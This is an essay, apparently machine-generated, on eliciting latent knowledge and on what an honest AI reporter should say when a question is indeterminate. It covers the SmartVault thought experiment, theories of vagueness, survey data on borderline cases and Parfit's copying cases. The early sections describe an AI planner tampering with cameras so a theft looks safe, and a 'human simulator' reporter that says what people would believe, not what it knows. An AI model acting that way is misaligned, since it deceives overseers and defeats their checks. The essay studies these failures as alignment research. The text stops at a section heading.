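# Questions without determinate answers: what an honest AI should report when human concepts break down

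## What it means to ask an AI a question that human concepts cannot settle

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including things its overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) laid out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment. They worry mainly that an AI will know the true answer and report something else.

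Sometimes, though, there may be no true answer to report. Suppose someone replaces every atom in a diamond, one at a time. Is it still the same diamond? Or suppose a machine copies a person and destroys the original. Did the person survive? An AI could know where every particle went and still have nothing in its model that settles these questions, because the problem is with the words "same" and "survive". Such questions are indeterminate, which means that all the relevant facts, together with the meaning of the words, fail to settle them. An honest AI still has to output something when an overseer asks one, and it isn't obvious what it should output.

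### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use a toy scenario called the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work out how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A planner (a search procedure) runs many action sequences through the predictor, scores each forecast video by how good it would look to a human, and carries out the highest-scoring sequence.

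Some sequences score well because the diamond is safe, and others because they put a fake on the pedestal or a picture in front of the lens. The video is the same either way. The owner could install more cameras, but a planner that searches widely enough may find a way to fool those too.

But the predictor must represent the difference internally. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, its computation has to include the tampering that produces the picture. The proposal is to extract this information with a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can train the reporter only on situations they understand, such as ones in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

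Two very different reporters get a perfect score on that training data. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about what happens in the vault into human terms. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person would believe after seeing them, so it gives the same answer for any two histories with the same footage and actions. A perfect theft produces the same footage as no theft. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage because it reproduces them.

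### Translating "where is the diamond?"

To see what a direct translator would have to do, Christiano and colleagues picture both the human and the predictor as Bayes nets, networks of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The human's network might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might have no such variable, and instead have one for each point in space, recording what is at position (x, y, z). This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the basic things and categories in the AI's model and those in ours. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement, describes the mapping between the two models as the core difficulty of the problem.

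In this example the mapping is short. For each position where the value is "diamond", it finds which of the human's options those coordinates fall under and sets the human's variable to that option.

The recipe assumes that "diamond" is one of the predictor's values. If a predictor models the world as atoms in empty space, it represents only carbon atoms at various positions, and the translation needs a further rule for which arrangements of carbon count as a diamond. The recipe also assumes there is exactly one diamond to find. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there isn't always a single diamond, and reply that Bayes nets can describe more complex relationships too. That reply seems right but limited. In a second footnote, they concede that they have no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do, "or even why we should expect them to exist".

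Suppose a thief cuts the diamond in half, leaves one half on the pedestal, puts the other in her pack, and grows new carbon onto each until both stones match the original in shape and weight. Where is the diamond? The predictor has the position of every atom at every moment. The loop checks the pedestal, detects a diamond, and sets the variable to "inside the SmartVault". It then checks the pack, detects a diamond, and overwrites the variable with "inside a robber's pack", so the final answer depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list the coordinates.

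A more careful rule doesn't obviously help. It could require the stone to contain atoms from the original, but both stones contain equal shares of them. It could require an unbroken path through space from the original to the present stone, but each stone has one. Or one could say that the diamond ceased to exist when it was cleaved, so neither location is right. Our ordinary way of talking about a particular diamond developed around stones that don't go through anything like this, and it gives no reason to prefer any of the three answers. The human simulator still outputs "inside the SmartVault" with full confidence, because a person who watches the footage sees a diamond on the pedestal.

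*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, a paper in the philosophy of language, describes people who call one thing "heavier than" another but have never distinguished mass from weight. An object on the moon could have more mass but less weight than an object on Earth. According to the paper, there is no determinate fact about whether the first object is heavier in their sense of the word, because their term "sort of stood for" each relation and did not determinately stand for either. As long as these people compare things side by side on Earth, the two relations agree and nobody has reason to notice that there are two. The phrase "the diamond" seems similar, since in any normal vault every sensible test for being that diamond gives the same result.

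### Four things that go by the name of ambiguity

The ELK literature tends to call problems of this kind "ambiguous", but the word covers too many different things. Christiano and colleagues apply it to how one should read a question, to a loosely defined quantity, and to futures in which it is unclear whether people still count as alive and healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) notes that "ambiguous" is itself ambiguous, since it can mean either doubtful or having several meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from language models that interpret unclear terms, deliberately keeps the word as an umbrella term on the grounds that the forms it covers are deeply intertwined. It is still useful for a reporter to distinguish these forms, because they need different remedies.

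A question can be unclear because one of its words has two meanings. "Is the diamond hot?" can be about the diamond's temperature or about whether it is stolen. Each reading has an answer, and the two answers may differ, so the remedy is to ask which is meant. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) cites a survey reporting that AI research has moved toward systems that detect an ambiguity and try to resolve it with the user.

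Context-dependent questions resemble ambiguous ones, but their words have a single meaning. A guard in the vault and the owner, phoning from another city, might both ask "Is the diamond here?" "Here" has the same meaning in both questions but refers to different places. To answer, the reporter needs to know who is asking and from where.

Under uncertainty, the question is clear but the answer is unknown. For example, if the lights in the vault fail for a minute, the predictor might give a 70% chance that the stone on the pedestal afterwards is the original and a 30% chance that it is a glass copy. It is one or the other, and a jeweller with a loupe could find out which.

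Other questions are indeterminate, such as the one about the cleaved diamond and its two regrown halves. A jeweller, a better sensor or a bigger predictor can't settle them. *On the Possibility of Indeterminacy* (2003), a philosophy dissertation, describes an indeterminate question as one that is unsettled "not merely epistemically, but metaphysically", and gives the number of clouds in the sky as an example. The distribution of water droplets seems to settle that there are some clouds, but not how many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes indeterminacy from uncertainty by whether inquiry could answer the question. According to the entry, most borderline questions are unanswerable only relative to a particular means of finding out, but a few, which it calls absolute borderline cases, are impossible to answer. Its examples include whether cutting one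 head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him.

Indeterminacy is easy to mistake for a double meaning because "what do you mean?" is a natural reply to both. The difference is in how the person can answer. Someone who asks whether the diamond is hot already has temperature or theft in mind and only has to say which. The owner of the cleaved diamond may have nothing further in mind. If she replies "count the one on the pedestal", she is deciding how to use the phrase from now on, not explaining what she meant earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes much the same distinction: an ambiguous word definitely has each of its two meanings, whereas a vague word can be made more precise in many acceptable ways.

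A question can be both ambiguous and indeterminate. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* uses the word "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even if the user picks emotional harm, it will often be indeterminate whether a particular case qualifies. So a clarifying question is worth asking, but it may not remove the indeterminacy.

Even when one question about a situation has no determinate answer, other questions about it can. In the case of the cleaved diamond, an owner could ask "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?" and "Did a thief carry part of the original stone out of the vault?" The answer to both is yes, and she would then know most of what she wanted to know.

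Philosophers dispute whether anything is indeterminate in this strong sense. *No fact of the matter* (2003) grants that most of us think some things are, and argues that keeping this view requires giving up the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or not true. Theories of vagueness differ on this and on what a truthful speaker may assert about such a case.

### Flag, refuse or pick a default

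A reporter needs an answer policy, a rule for handling indeterminate questions. It can flag the problem by saying that the question has no settled answer here, preferably with the facts that make it so (a thief split the diamond and regrew both halves). It can refuse to answer. Or it can pick a default and answer yes or no according to some convention, such as counting a diamond as gone once a thief has removed any substantial part of it.

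A bare refusal looks the same whatever caused it, so the owner cannot tell whether the diamond was cleaved or the reporter lacks the information. A default answer is short and easy to act on, but part of it is a convention, and the owner will take it for a finding about her diamond unless somebody told her the convention beforehand. The coordinate loop above also follows a default policy, though nobody chose it. Flags are the most informative of the three but also the easiest to abuse, because a reporter that can always output "it depends what you mean by *the diamond*" can avoid reporting an ordinary theft.

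Christiano and colleagues allow one kind of evasive answer. When people have no concepts for an event, the reporter may attribute the outcome to chance or to something the AI doesn't understand. This exception doesn't obviously cover the cleaved diamond, where the owner can follow every step of what the thief did and only the final question, put in her own words, has no answer.

### A threat to ELK, or noise

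Christiano and colleagues mostly treat such cases as noise. They think research on ELK "should ignore" border cases, and they aim for narrow elicitation, which covers only questions whose answer would be clear to someone who knew what had happened. A training method has failed if the resulting model reports a stolen diamond as safe, whatever the model outputs about regrown halves. They add that if things are going well, nobody should need an answer in the unclear cases, because something has already gone wrong once it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy.

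On the other reading the cases are a threat, because they call into question whether "honest answer" is well defined. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give an exact definition, which makes the difficulty easy to locate. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if and only if, for every possible value *ŷ*,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the agent observes),

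where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. In other words, the honest answer is the agent's best guess. For this to make sense, *Y* has to be a variable in the agent's model. The paper assumes that it always is, which sets ontology mismatch aside, and its authors ask in their discussion of limitations what it would even mean to answer honestly about a variable that "does not map to anything in your world model". The cleaved diamond is a milder relative of that problem. There the owner's variable maps onto two things, and the definition is silent on which of them to use.

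ELK remains unsolved in 2026 even without this complication. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback throughout training. Researchers have moved their experiments to real language models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that simple techniques notably raised the honesty of three heavily censored Chinese models that had scored below 30%.

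Which reading is right depends on how common the unclear cases are. If the AI's model were a more detailed version of ours, with atoms in place of objects, "diamond" would translate clearly in almost every case, and only thefts involving implausible tools would be unclear. Christiano and colleagues think such a simple mismatch is unlikely. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's model is neither finer nor coarser than ours and may contain nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction. Even "Is the diamond in the room?" might then have no clear translation.

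A decent reply, at least for diamonds, is that a predictor has to get many things right that depend on whether the diamond is there, such as what a scale will read, how light will scatter and what a jeweller will say next week. It would be surprising if a predictor got all of these right without something inside it that tracked the diamond. The reply is much weaker for questions whose answer makes no difference to any observation. Whether a copied person survived seems to be such a question, since the copy will walk, talk and remember in the same way either way.

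## A diamond replaced atom by atom: theories of vagueness and what a truthful speaker may assert

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways of stealing a diamond. They call it a central example of undetectable robbery when a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one, and a non-central example when a thief replaces the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms, one by one over many years. The distinction matters to them because, when they test a training method, a critic can defeat it only by describing a reporter whose answer is unambiguously wrong, and the slow swap doesn't provide such a case.

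That is a sensible way to run the research, but it doesn't help the owner, who may still ask halfway through the slow swap whether the diamond on the pedestal is hers. Philosophers have studied cases like this as problems of vagueness, and they disagree about what a truthful person may say about them.

### The argument from one atom

A one-carat diamond weighs 0.2 grams and contains about 10²² carbon atoms. (To finish in thirty years, the thief would have to swap about ten trillion atoms a second. Suppose she can.) Here is an argument that she never steals anything:

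1. Before any swaps, the stone on the pedestal is the original diamond.
2. For every number *n*, if the stone is the original diamond after *n* swaps, it is still the original diamond after *n* + 1 swaps.
3. So the stone is the original diamond after 10²² swaps, when none of its original atoms remain.

The starting point is trivial, and the one-swap premise is hard to deny because it seems absurd that a diamond could cease to exist by losing one atom and gaining another just like it. The conclusion follows from applying that premise 10²² times. This is a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, trace it to Eubulides of Miletus in the 4th century BCE. In their version, 100,000 grains of wheat make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain makes a heap.

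Some people will accept that the owner still has her diamond, since living bodies also replace their matter and we still count them as the same bodies. But the problem returns if the thief does all her work in one night and only the number of atoms she swaps varies. Swapping one atom leaves the owner with her diamond. If swapping *n* atoms does, then so does swapping *n* + 1. It follows that the owner still has her diamond after the thief swaps all 10²² atoms in one night, but that is the same as taking the diamond and leaving a different one in its place. The reasoning must therefore be flawed, whether or not the diamond survives slow replacement.

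The owner might ask whether there is a diamond on the pedestal, or whether it is the original diamond. The answer to the first question is yes throughout, because each swap replaces one carbon atom with another. The argument makes the second question hard to answer. That answer depends on the stone's history, since a stone with half its atoms swapped has the same appearance, weight and refraction as before.

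Questions about identity raise a further difficulty. In *Varieties of Vagueness*, Merricks points to a 1978 argument by Gareth Evans, which is roughly this. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the stone on the pedestal is the original diamond. Then the stone has the property of being indeterminately identical to the original. The original lacks that property, because it is determinately identical to itself. Things with different properties are different things, so the stone is not the original, and the question has an answer. A common reply, due to David Lewis, is that the indeterminacy lies in the words. The phrase "the original diamond" could refer to any of several candidates (one that ends after a third of the swaps, one that ends after half, and so on), so Evans's argument has no single object as its subject. The theories below mostly treat vagueness as a feature of language or of our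 knowledge, so their defenders can give some version of this reply.

### A sharp line that nobody can find

Epistemicists reject the one-swap premise. They think one particular swap turns the original diamond into a different one, but that we can't know which. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, keeps classical logic and the principle that every statement is either true or false, and says that borderline cases have answers we can't know. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, contrasts epistemicism with "indeterminist" views, on which there really is a shadowy region between the red things and the others.

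According to Williamson, we couldn't find the line because the meaning of a word depends on how people use it, in a way too complicated for us to trace. If people had spoken slightly differently, the line would have fallen at a different swap, so even someone who guessed the right swap would only have been lucky. Alxatib and Pelletier give a simpler explanation. The cases on either side of the line provide the same evidence, so nobody can know that the line falls between them.

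Halfway through the replacement, a truthful epistemicist says "I don't know." Epistemicism is the most convenient theory for ELK, because "Is it the original diamond?" always has an answer, and the definition of an honest answer as the agent's best guess applies unchanged. It may also imply that an AI with a much more detailed model of human language than ours might locate the line when we can't, in which case an honest reporter should say which atom's replacement crossed it.

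Epistemicism is hard to accept, though, because it implies that the habits of English speakers, who have never had any practice of counting atoms in diamonds, picked out one number from among 10²².

### Many acceptable lines

The more common view is that nobody ever drew a line. Varzi (2003) explains in *Vagueness* that our concept of "bald" and our linguistic practices don't specify an exact number of hairs. Supervaluationists base a theory of truth on this. They consider every precisification of a vague word, meaning every admissible way of making it exact. They count a statement as true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

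Suppose for simplicity that "the original diamond" has just three precisifications, which require the stone to keep at least 30%, 50% or 70% of its original atoms. When 80% remain, "this is the original diamond" is true on all three, so it is true. When 20% remain, it is false on all three, so it is false. When 60% remain, it is true on two and false on one, so it is neither true nor false, and a truthful speaker says that it is indeterminate whether this is the original diamond.

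The sorites argument fails because the one-swap premise is false on every precisification. Each precisification has a swap at which the stone stops being the original. That swap differs between precisifications, so nobody can produce a counterexample, which might be why the premise seems so compelling.

Kit Fine, who worked out supervaluationism for vagueness in 1975, was particularly interested in what he called penumbral connections, logical links between vague statements that hold even when the statements themselves are unsettled. For example, if the stone is the original after 60% of the swaps, then it was also the original after 50%. This conditional is true because it holds on every precisification. A supervaluationist can therefore assert quite a lot halfway through the swap, including "either this is the original diamond or it isn't" and "if it is still the original today, it was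 yesterday."

The theory has two main problems. First, a supervaluationist must accept that some swap ended the original diamond, without accepting this of any particular swap. Second, some ordinary ways of reasoning fail once the language contains the word "definitely". From "the stone is the original", one may infer "the stone is definitely the original", because a statement is true only if it is true on every precisification. But one may not conclude "if the stone is the original, then it is definitely the original", because that conditional fails in borderline cases. Alxatib and Pelletier note that the problem also affects other reasoning that starts from a supposition, such as proof by contradiction.

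### Half true, neither, or both

Perhaps truth comes in degrees. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, sets out the usual rules. Every statement *A* has a value ν(*A*) between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true), and

- ν(not *A*) = 1 − ν(*A*)
- ν(*A* and *B*) = the smaller of ν(*A*) and ν(*B*)
- ν(*A* or *B*) = the larger of ν(*A*) and ν(*B*).

Suppose each swap the thief makes lowers the degree of truth of "this is the original diamond" by 10⁻²². On one standard rule for conditionals, "if *A* then *B*" falls short of complete truth by however much *B* is less true than *A*. Each instance of the one-swap premise then has the value 1 − 10⁻²². The argument seems good because every step is almost perfectly true, and it goes wrong because 10²² tiny losses add up to a complete one. This seems the most natural explanation of the argument's appeal.

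Halfway through, a truthful speaker says "that's half true." But the same rules make "this is the original diamond and it isn't" half true, because each part has the value 0.5. Many philosophers, including Williamson, think a contradiction should be plainly false. It is also unclear what could make the value exactly 0.5 rather than 0.4999. The even decline was only an assumption, and nothing about diamonds supports it over a curve that stays near 1 until most of the original atoms are gone.

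Three-valued logic keeps only 1, 0 and one value in between, instead of a long list of degrees. With the same rules and a middle value of 0.5, logicians get two quite different theories depending on how they interpret that value.

On one interpretation, known as strong Kleene logic, the middle value means "neither true nor false". The one-swap premise then gets the middle value too, so the argument has a premise that isn't true. Halfway through the replacement, a truthful speaker can't assert "this is the original diamond" or its negation. She can't even assert "either it is or it isn't", which also gets the middle value. She can describe the swap, but she has nothing to assert in answer to the owner's question.

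Alxatib and Pelletier describe an awkward choice for anyone who uses such logics, which is whether to count "if *p* then *p*" as true when *p* has the middle value. If it isn't true, then one can validly infer *p* from *p*, but the matching conditional isn't a logical truth. If it is true, then in many of these systems "if *p* then not *p*" is also true for a borderline *p*, because *p* and its negation have the same value. Halfway through the swap, it would be true that if this is the original diamond, then it is not the original diamond.

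Ripley defends the other interpretation, on which the middle value means "both true and false". A truthful speaker halfway through the replacement may then sincerely say "it is the original diamond and it isn't". On this view, all the premises of the sorites argument are true, but the rule that takes us from *A* and "if *A* then *B*" to *B* fails. When *A* is both true and false and *B* is only false, the conditional still counts as true (because *A* is false), but *B* isn't true. That rule is hard to give up, since almost all everyday reasoning uses it.

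Other theories are more radical. Braun and Sider, in *Vague So Untrue*, revive a view they call semantic nihilism, on which one must eliminate vagueness before notions like truth apply at all. Taken strictly, this means a truthful speaker could assert nothing in vague words, even before the first atom is swapped, so any usable version needs a looser standard for ordinary talk. MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, proposes that vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. The owner who hasn't decided what to count as her diamond fits this description. On MacFarlane's view, a speaker who won't say yes or no may know all the facts but not have decided where to draw the line.

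### The edge of the borderline region

Suppose that, as the atoms are replaced, a reporter outputs "yes" at first, "it is indeterminate" in the middle and "no" near the end. One replacement must be the last at which it outputs "yes". But if one atom can't make the difference between the original diamond and another diamond, it presumably can't make the difference between *definitely* the original diamond and a borderline case either, so the sorites argument works just as well for "definitely the original".

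Higher-order vagueness is the apparent lack of a sharp edge to the borderline region. It seems to produce borderline cases of borderline cases, and then borderline cases of those. Alxatib and Pelletier point out that it is difficult to stop this regress partway, because any reason for stopping at a higher level would have been an equally good reason not to admit a borderline region in the first place.

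A supervaluationist can respond by making the word "admissible" vague. It is clearly inadmissible to say that a diamond ceases to exist after one swap, and clearly admissible, let's say, to put the line at half the atoms. Some precisifications between those are neither clearly admissible nor clearly inadmissible. When the stone's status depends on one of them, it is indeterminate whether its status is indeterminate. The same move can be repeated for "clearly admissible", and so on without end. The psychologist Nicolao Bonini and his colleagues (1999) objected that people are unlikely to keep all these boundaries in their heads. Alxatib and Pelletier remain neutral on that, but they find a double standard in a related objection. Bonini's group complained that nobody is aware of a sharp edge to the borderline region, but the theory they favoured also has a sharp line that nobody is aware of.

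According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sceptics about the higher levels find it telling that people never talk about "borderline borderline cases". Defenders answer that people avoid the phrase because the repetition is confusing, just as they avoid repeating "million", though both make perfect sense. According to *Higher-Order Vagueness and the Vagueness of 'Vague'* (2003), Roy Sorensen argued that the word "vague" is itself vague, and Dominic Hyde used this to argue that any word with borderline cases must have borderline borderline cases. The paper supports Michael Tye's objection that this conclusion is too strong.

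The problem also arises for the other theories. A three-valued logic has two sharp boundaries where classical logic has one. A theory of degrees gives the stone an exact value after every swap. Epistemicists have the least difficulty with it because they already believe in sharp boundaries, and they can add that we sometimes don't know whether we know.

A reporter who flags borderline cases must still choose somewhat arbitrarily where to start and stop flagging, but no longer has to pick a point in the middle of the swap at which to switch answers. This is an improvement, because flagging slightly too early or too late is a much smaller mistake than a confident "yes" in the middle would be.

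### Is "I don't know" a truthful answer?

A predictor that has followed every atom seems to have all the relevant information about the swap, so it would be odd for its reporter to claim ignorance. Dorr (2003) builds a theory of vagueness on this idea in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*.

Dorr compares two questions about a glass. A woman can see just well enough to tell that the glass is between 60% and 70% full. If someone who can't see it asks, "Is the glass at least 65% full?", she should say "I don't know", since either yes or no might be wrong. If he asks instead, "Is the glass pretty full?", she again won't want to say yes or no, but "I don't know" would mislead him into thinking that she can't see the glass very well. She does better to say "it's around two-thirds full", "sort of" or "it's a borderline case". Silence is a poor option too, since he may think that she didn't hear him.

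To explain the reluctance without appealing to ignorance, Dorr imagines two explorers who are looking for fruit trees in a jungle and can make only two noises. A hoot suggests a tree with a lot of fruit, and a yelp suggests one with less. If one explorer finds a middling tree, she has to hoot or yelp for her partner to learn about it, though either noise will make him less confident of the true number. If he can instead see that she has found a tree but can't see the fruit, she can stay silent in the hard cases. Once he expects this, he will infer from a hoot or a yelp that the case isn't hard. A hoot at a middling tree would then mislead him even more, so she has even more reason to stay silent, even if she has counted every piece of fruit.

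On this account, an honest reporter halfway through the atom swap should say something like "about half of its atoms have been replaced." "I don't know" would lead the owner to check the sensors, and a bare "yes" or "no" would make her think the case was clearer than it is. But Dorr thinks "Yes, it's about two-thirds full" and "No, it's about two-thirds full" are both more or less acceptable, because the added detail cancels the misleading suggestion. So a reporter with a default answer could remain truthful by Dorr's standard if it always stated the facts alongside that answer.

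The comparison of the two glasses doesn't refute epistemicism, however, because a statement can mislead and still be true. In Dorr's example, "yes" is a true but misleading answer to "Is there water in the glass?" when the glass contains only a few drops. An epistemicist can likewise say that "I don't know" is true, because the speaker doesn't know where the line falls, but misleading, because listeners assume a more ordinary kind of ignorance.

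Dorr's more ambitious argument starts from a threat to the theory. Almost everyone who has written about vagueness accepts unknowability, the principle that if it is indeterminate whether something is so, nobody knows that it is so. It follows that the woman doesn't know that the glass is pretty full. If it is pretty full, then she is ignorant of that fact, and her ignorance explains why she won't say yes, which contradicts Dorr's theory. So the glass isn't pretty full. But the same reasoning shows that it isn't *not* pretty full, which is a contradiction.

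Dorr responds by giving up the claim that borderline cases are unknowable. On his view, it is indeterminate in the borderline case whether the woman knows that the glass is pretty full. This has an odd consequence for ELK, because if it is indeterminate whether the predictor knows that the stone is the original diamond, it seems to be indeterminate whether a reporter that doesn't output "yes" has withheld something the predictor knows.

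Dorr's case against unknowability depends on the law of excluded middle. Suppose the star Arcturus is a colour between red and orange. "Every star with a surface temperature between 3,000 and 5,000 kelvins is red or orange" and "Arcturus is such a star" both sound fine, but their consequence, "Arcturus is red or orange", sounds wrong. Dorr thinks it is true, but that we avoid saying it because it invites the question "Which?", to which we have no good answer. On this view, speakers should assert what is determinately true unless it too naturally suggests an unanswerable question.

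If excluded middle and unknowability both hold, then a glass filled to two thirds either counts as pretty full or doesn't, and people can never learn which. Dorr finds this deeply repugnant to common sense and thinks it is what really bothers people about epistemicism. The diamond's owner might well agree with Dorr if she were told that the stone either is her diamond or isn't, and that nobody could ever find out which. But epistemicists happily assert such things, and philosophers who reject excluded middle (as *No fact of the matter* recommends for anyone who believes in indeterminacy) don't draw these conclusions. So the argument mostly has force for people who already share both of Dorr's starting points.

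### How people describe borderline cases

Philosophers tend to rely on their own sense of what one would say. Several researchers have asked other people.

Bonini's group gave questionnaires to 652 students at Italian universities. Some gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and others gave the greatest height that makes it false. In the first study the averages were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm. The researchers concluded that people think of "tall" as having a sharp boundary and are unsure where it is. They attributed the 11 cm gap to this uncertainty rather than to a borderline region, since people would rather withhold a word than misapply it and so leave a margin on each side.

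Alxatib and Pelletier tested this interpretation by giving people a way to express ignorance. They showed 76 undergraduates at Simon Fraser University a picture of a police line-up with five men, whose heights ranged from 5′4″ to 6′6″. For each man, the students marked four sentences as "true", "false" or "can't tell". The answers for the tallest and shortest men were nearly unanimous. The man in the middle, at 5′11″, produced these results:

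| Sentence | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Fewer than one student in ten chose "can't tell" for either of the simple sentences. If the students had thought there was a fact about whether he was tall and that they didn't know it, we would expect more of them to choose that answer. A referee suggested that students might have avoided "can't tell" because it sounded like giving up. Alxatib and Pelletier answer that cautious students should then also have marked "tall and not tall" false, but more of them marked it true than false.

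Students were also more willing to call a sentence false than to call its negation true. 67.1% marked "he is not tall" as false, but only 46.1% marked "he is tall" as true. Supervaluationists would expect this, since in a borderline case neither sentence is true on every precisification. They wouldn't expect 44.7% to agree that he was both tall and not tall, which is false on every precisification. Of those who agreed that he was neither tall nor not tall, 53.7% also agreed that he was both.

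Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "tall" has a strict sense (tall on every precisification) and a loose one (tall on at least one), and that listeners choose the most informative sense that isn't trivially empty. Listeners therefore take "he is tall" and "he is not tall" strictly, and both are false of a borderline man. Nobody could be tall and not tall in the strict sense, so listeners take "tall and not tall" loosely, and it is true of him. This explains why someone might deny each half of a sentence and accept the whole. But only 32.4% of the students who accepted the contradiction denied both halves. More than half (55.9%) marked one of the two simple sentences as true and the other as false, and the proposal explains their answers less well.

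Ripley used a scale instead of a choice between true and false. He showed 149 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square. The circle was far from the square in the first pair and touching it in the last. Each student rated one of four sentences for all seven pairs, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). All four sentences were contradictions in classical logic, such as "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square."

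About half the students (76) gave ratings that rose towards the middle pairs and then fell. Only 14 gave every pair the lowest rating, as you would expect from someone who thinks contradictions are always completely false. Students disagreed about which pair was the most borderline, so the average for each pair understates how strongly individuals agreed. The highest of those averages was 4.1, almost exactly the middle of the scale, which would fit the view that truth comes in degrees. But when Ripley took each student's highest rating, the average was 5.3 and the most common value was 7. On the usual rules for degrees of truth, a contradiction can't be more than half true, so a defender of degrees has to explain why so many people agreed with one completely.

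Ripley also tested whether the students had changed the standard for "near" halfway through the sentence, and so never agreed to a real contradiction. He included sentences such as "the circle both is and isn't near the square", in which "near the square" occurs only once, and agreement was about the same. That rules out the simplest version of the idea, on which each occurrence of "near" can have a different standard, just as "you" can refer to a different person each time it is said. Ripley allows that a subtler version survives, in which people judge the two halves of the thought separately and the standard shifts in between. He thinks that this and his own theory, on which borderline contradictions are true, explain the results best. Unlike its rivals, his theory has to explain why people didn't agree more strongly.

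Other groups have since obtained similar results. A talk abstract from Stockholm University cites experiments by Phil Serchuk's group (2011) and Paul Égré's group (2013), along with these two, as evidence that people accept such sentences to a significant extent.

It is hard to refute a theory of vagueness with a questionnaire. As Ripley points out, people's answers depend both on what the words mean and on how people handle the task, so a theorist can usually keep the theory and attribute conflicting answers to the task. An epistemicist can say that the students were wrong, although it would be good to know why they made this mistake and not another. Even if most students agree with a contradiction, that does not show that it is true.

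The results are more useful as evidence of how listeners will interpret an answer. They give Dorr some support, since people who could see the man clearly rarely chose "can't tell". They also suggest that "it is and it isn't" would be a risky answer for a reporter to give. Almost as many students called that wording false as called it true, so many owners might take it for nonsense.

It isn't clear how far any of this carries over to the diamond. "Tall" and "near" each depend on a single quantity that the students could see. Alxatib and Pelletier deliberately chose such words, and mention "religion" as a word that varies along many dimensions. "The original diamond" seems more like "religion", because whether the stone still counts as the original may depend on how many atoms the thief has swapped, how quickly she worked, and whether she has been assembling the old atoms into a second diamond.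 A reporter that said only that about half of the atoms had been replaced would leave out the second diamond, which would probably matter more to the owner.

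## A copied person: telling indeterminacy from uncertainty in a reported probability

The diamond's owner might settle for an account of what happened to the atoms, but that is harder to accept when the question is about a person. Suppose a machine scans every cell in Alice's body, destroys her, and builds two exact copies of her from new matter. Both copies remember walking in. If an overseer asks the reporter whether Alice survived, the facts about her atoms may not determine the answer.

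If the reporter gives a probability, the overseer may not notice that anything is wrong. "50%" could mean that the predictor can't predict what the machine will do, or that it can predict this exactly but the word "survive" doesn't cover the outcome.

### Parfit's empty questions

The philosopher Derek Parfit made cases like this famous. In the simplest one, teletransportation, a machine destroys a traveller on Earth and builds a single copy on Mars. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit reports that some people regard this as just the fastest way to travel, while others think the traveller is making a terrible mistake, because the person who wakes up on Mars is only a replica. Both groups agree that the person on Mars is exactly like the traveller, but they disagree about whether it is the same person.

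A second copy is a problem for people who call the process travel. Alice can't be identical to both copies, because then they would be identical to each other, and they are two people. Nothing favours one copy over the other, so it seems that she is neither of them and therefore died. But these same people would have said she survived if the machine had built only one copy, and it is odd that building another in the next booth should kill her.

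Parfit (1993) describes a surgical version called My Division, in which each half of his brain goes into a different body. He claims that we can ask what would happen to him, but that the question has no answer. He makes the same claim about a series of cases in which scientists replace more and more of his cells with copies of Greta Garbo's. He would survive the first few operations but not the last, which would leave only a replica of Garbo. A University of Notre Dame handout reproduces his view that in the middle cases even "Am I about to die?" has no answer.

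Parfit calls such questions empty. Dynomight's blog post *Reasons and Persons*, about Parfit's book of the same name, retells his analogy of a club that stops meeting. Some years later, most of the members start to meet again in the same place and under the same name. Is it the same club? Anyone who knows who met, when and where already knows everything that happened, so answering the question amounts to deciding what "same club" means.

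A question is empty if its answer would add nothing to what we know about the events, but the ordinary meaning of the words might still favour one answer, so an empty question is not quite the same as an indeterminate one. A set of discussion questions from NYU asks how a question can be empty and still have a right answer, as Parfit seems to suggest. It also notes that everyone already thinks a ship is nothing over and above its parts and their history, yet people still argue about the ship of Theseus. Uzquiano's lecture notes, *What Matters in Survival*, hold that no description of the double copying is the true one, though we could stipulate an answer, and "neither copy is Alice" may be the best description. A reporter could therefore have a decent reason to default to "no" without having discovered that Alice died.

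### Views on which the question has an answer

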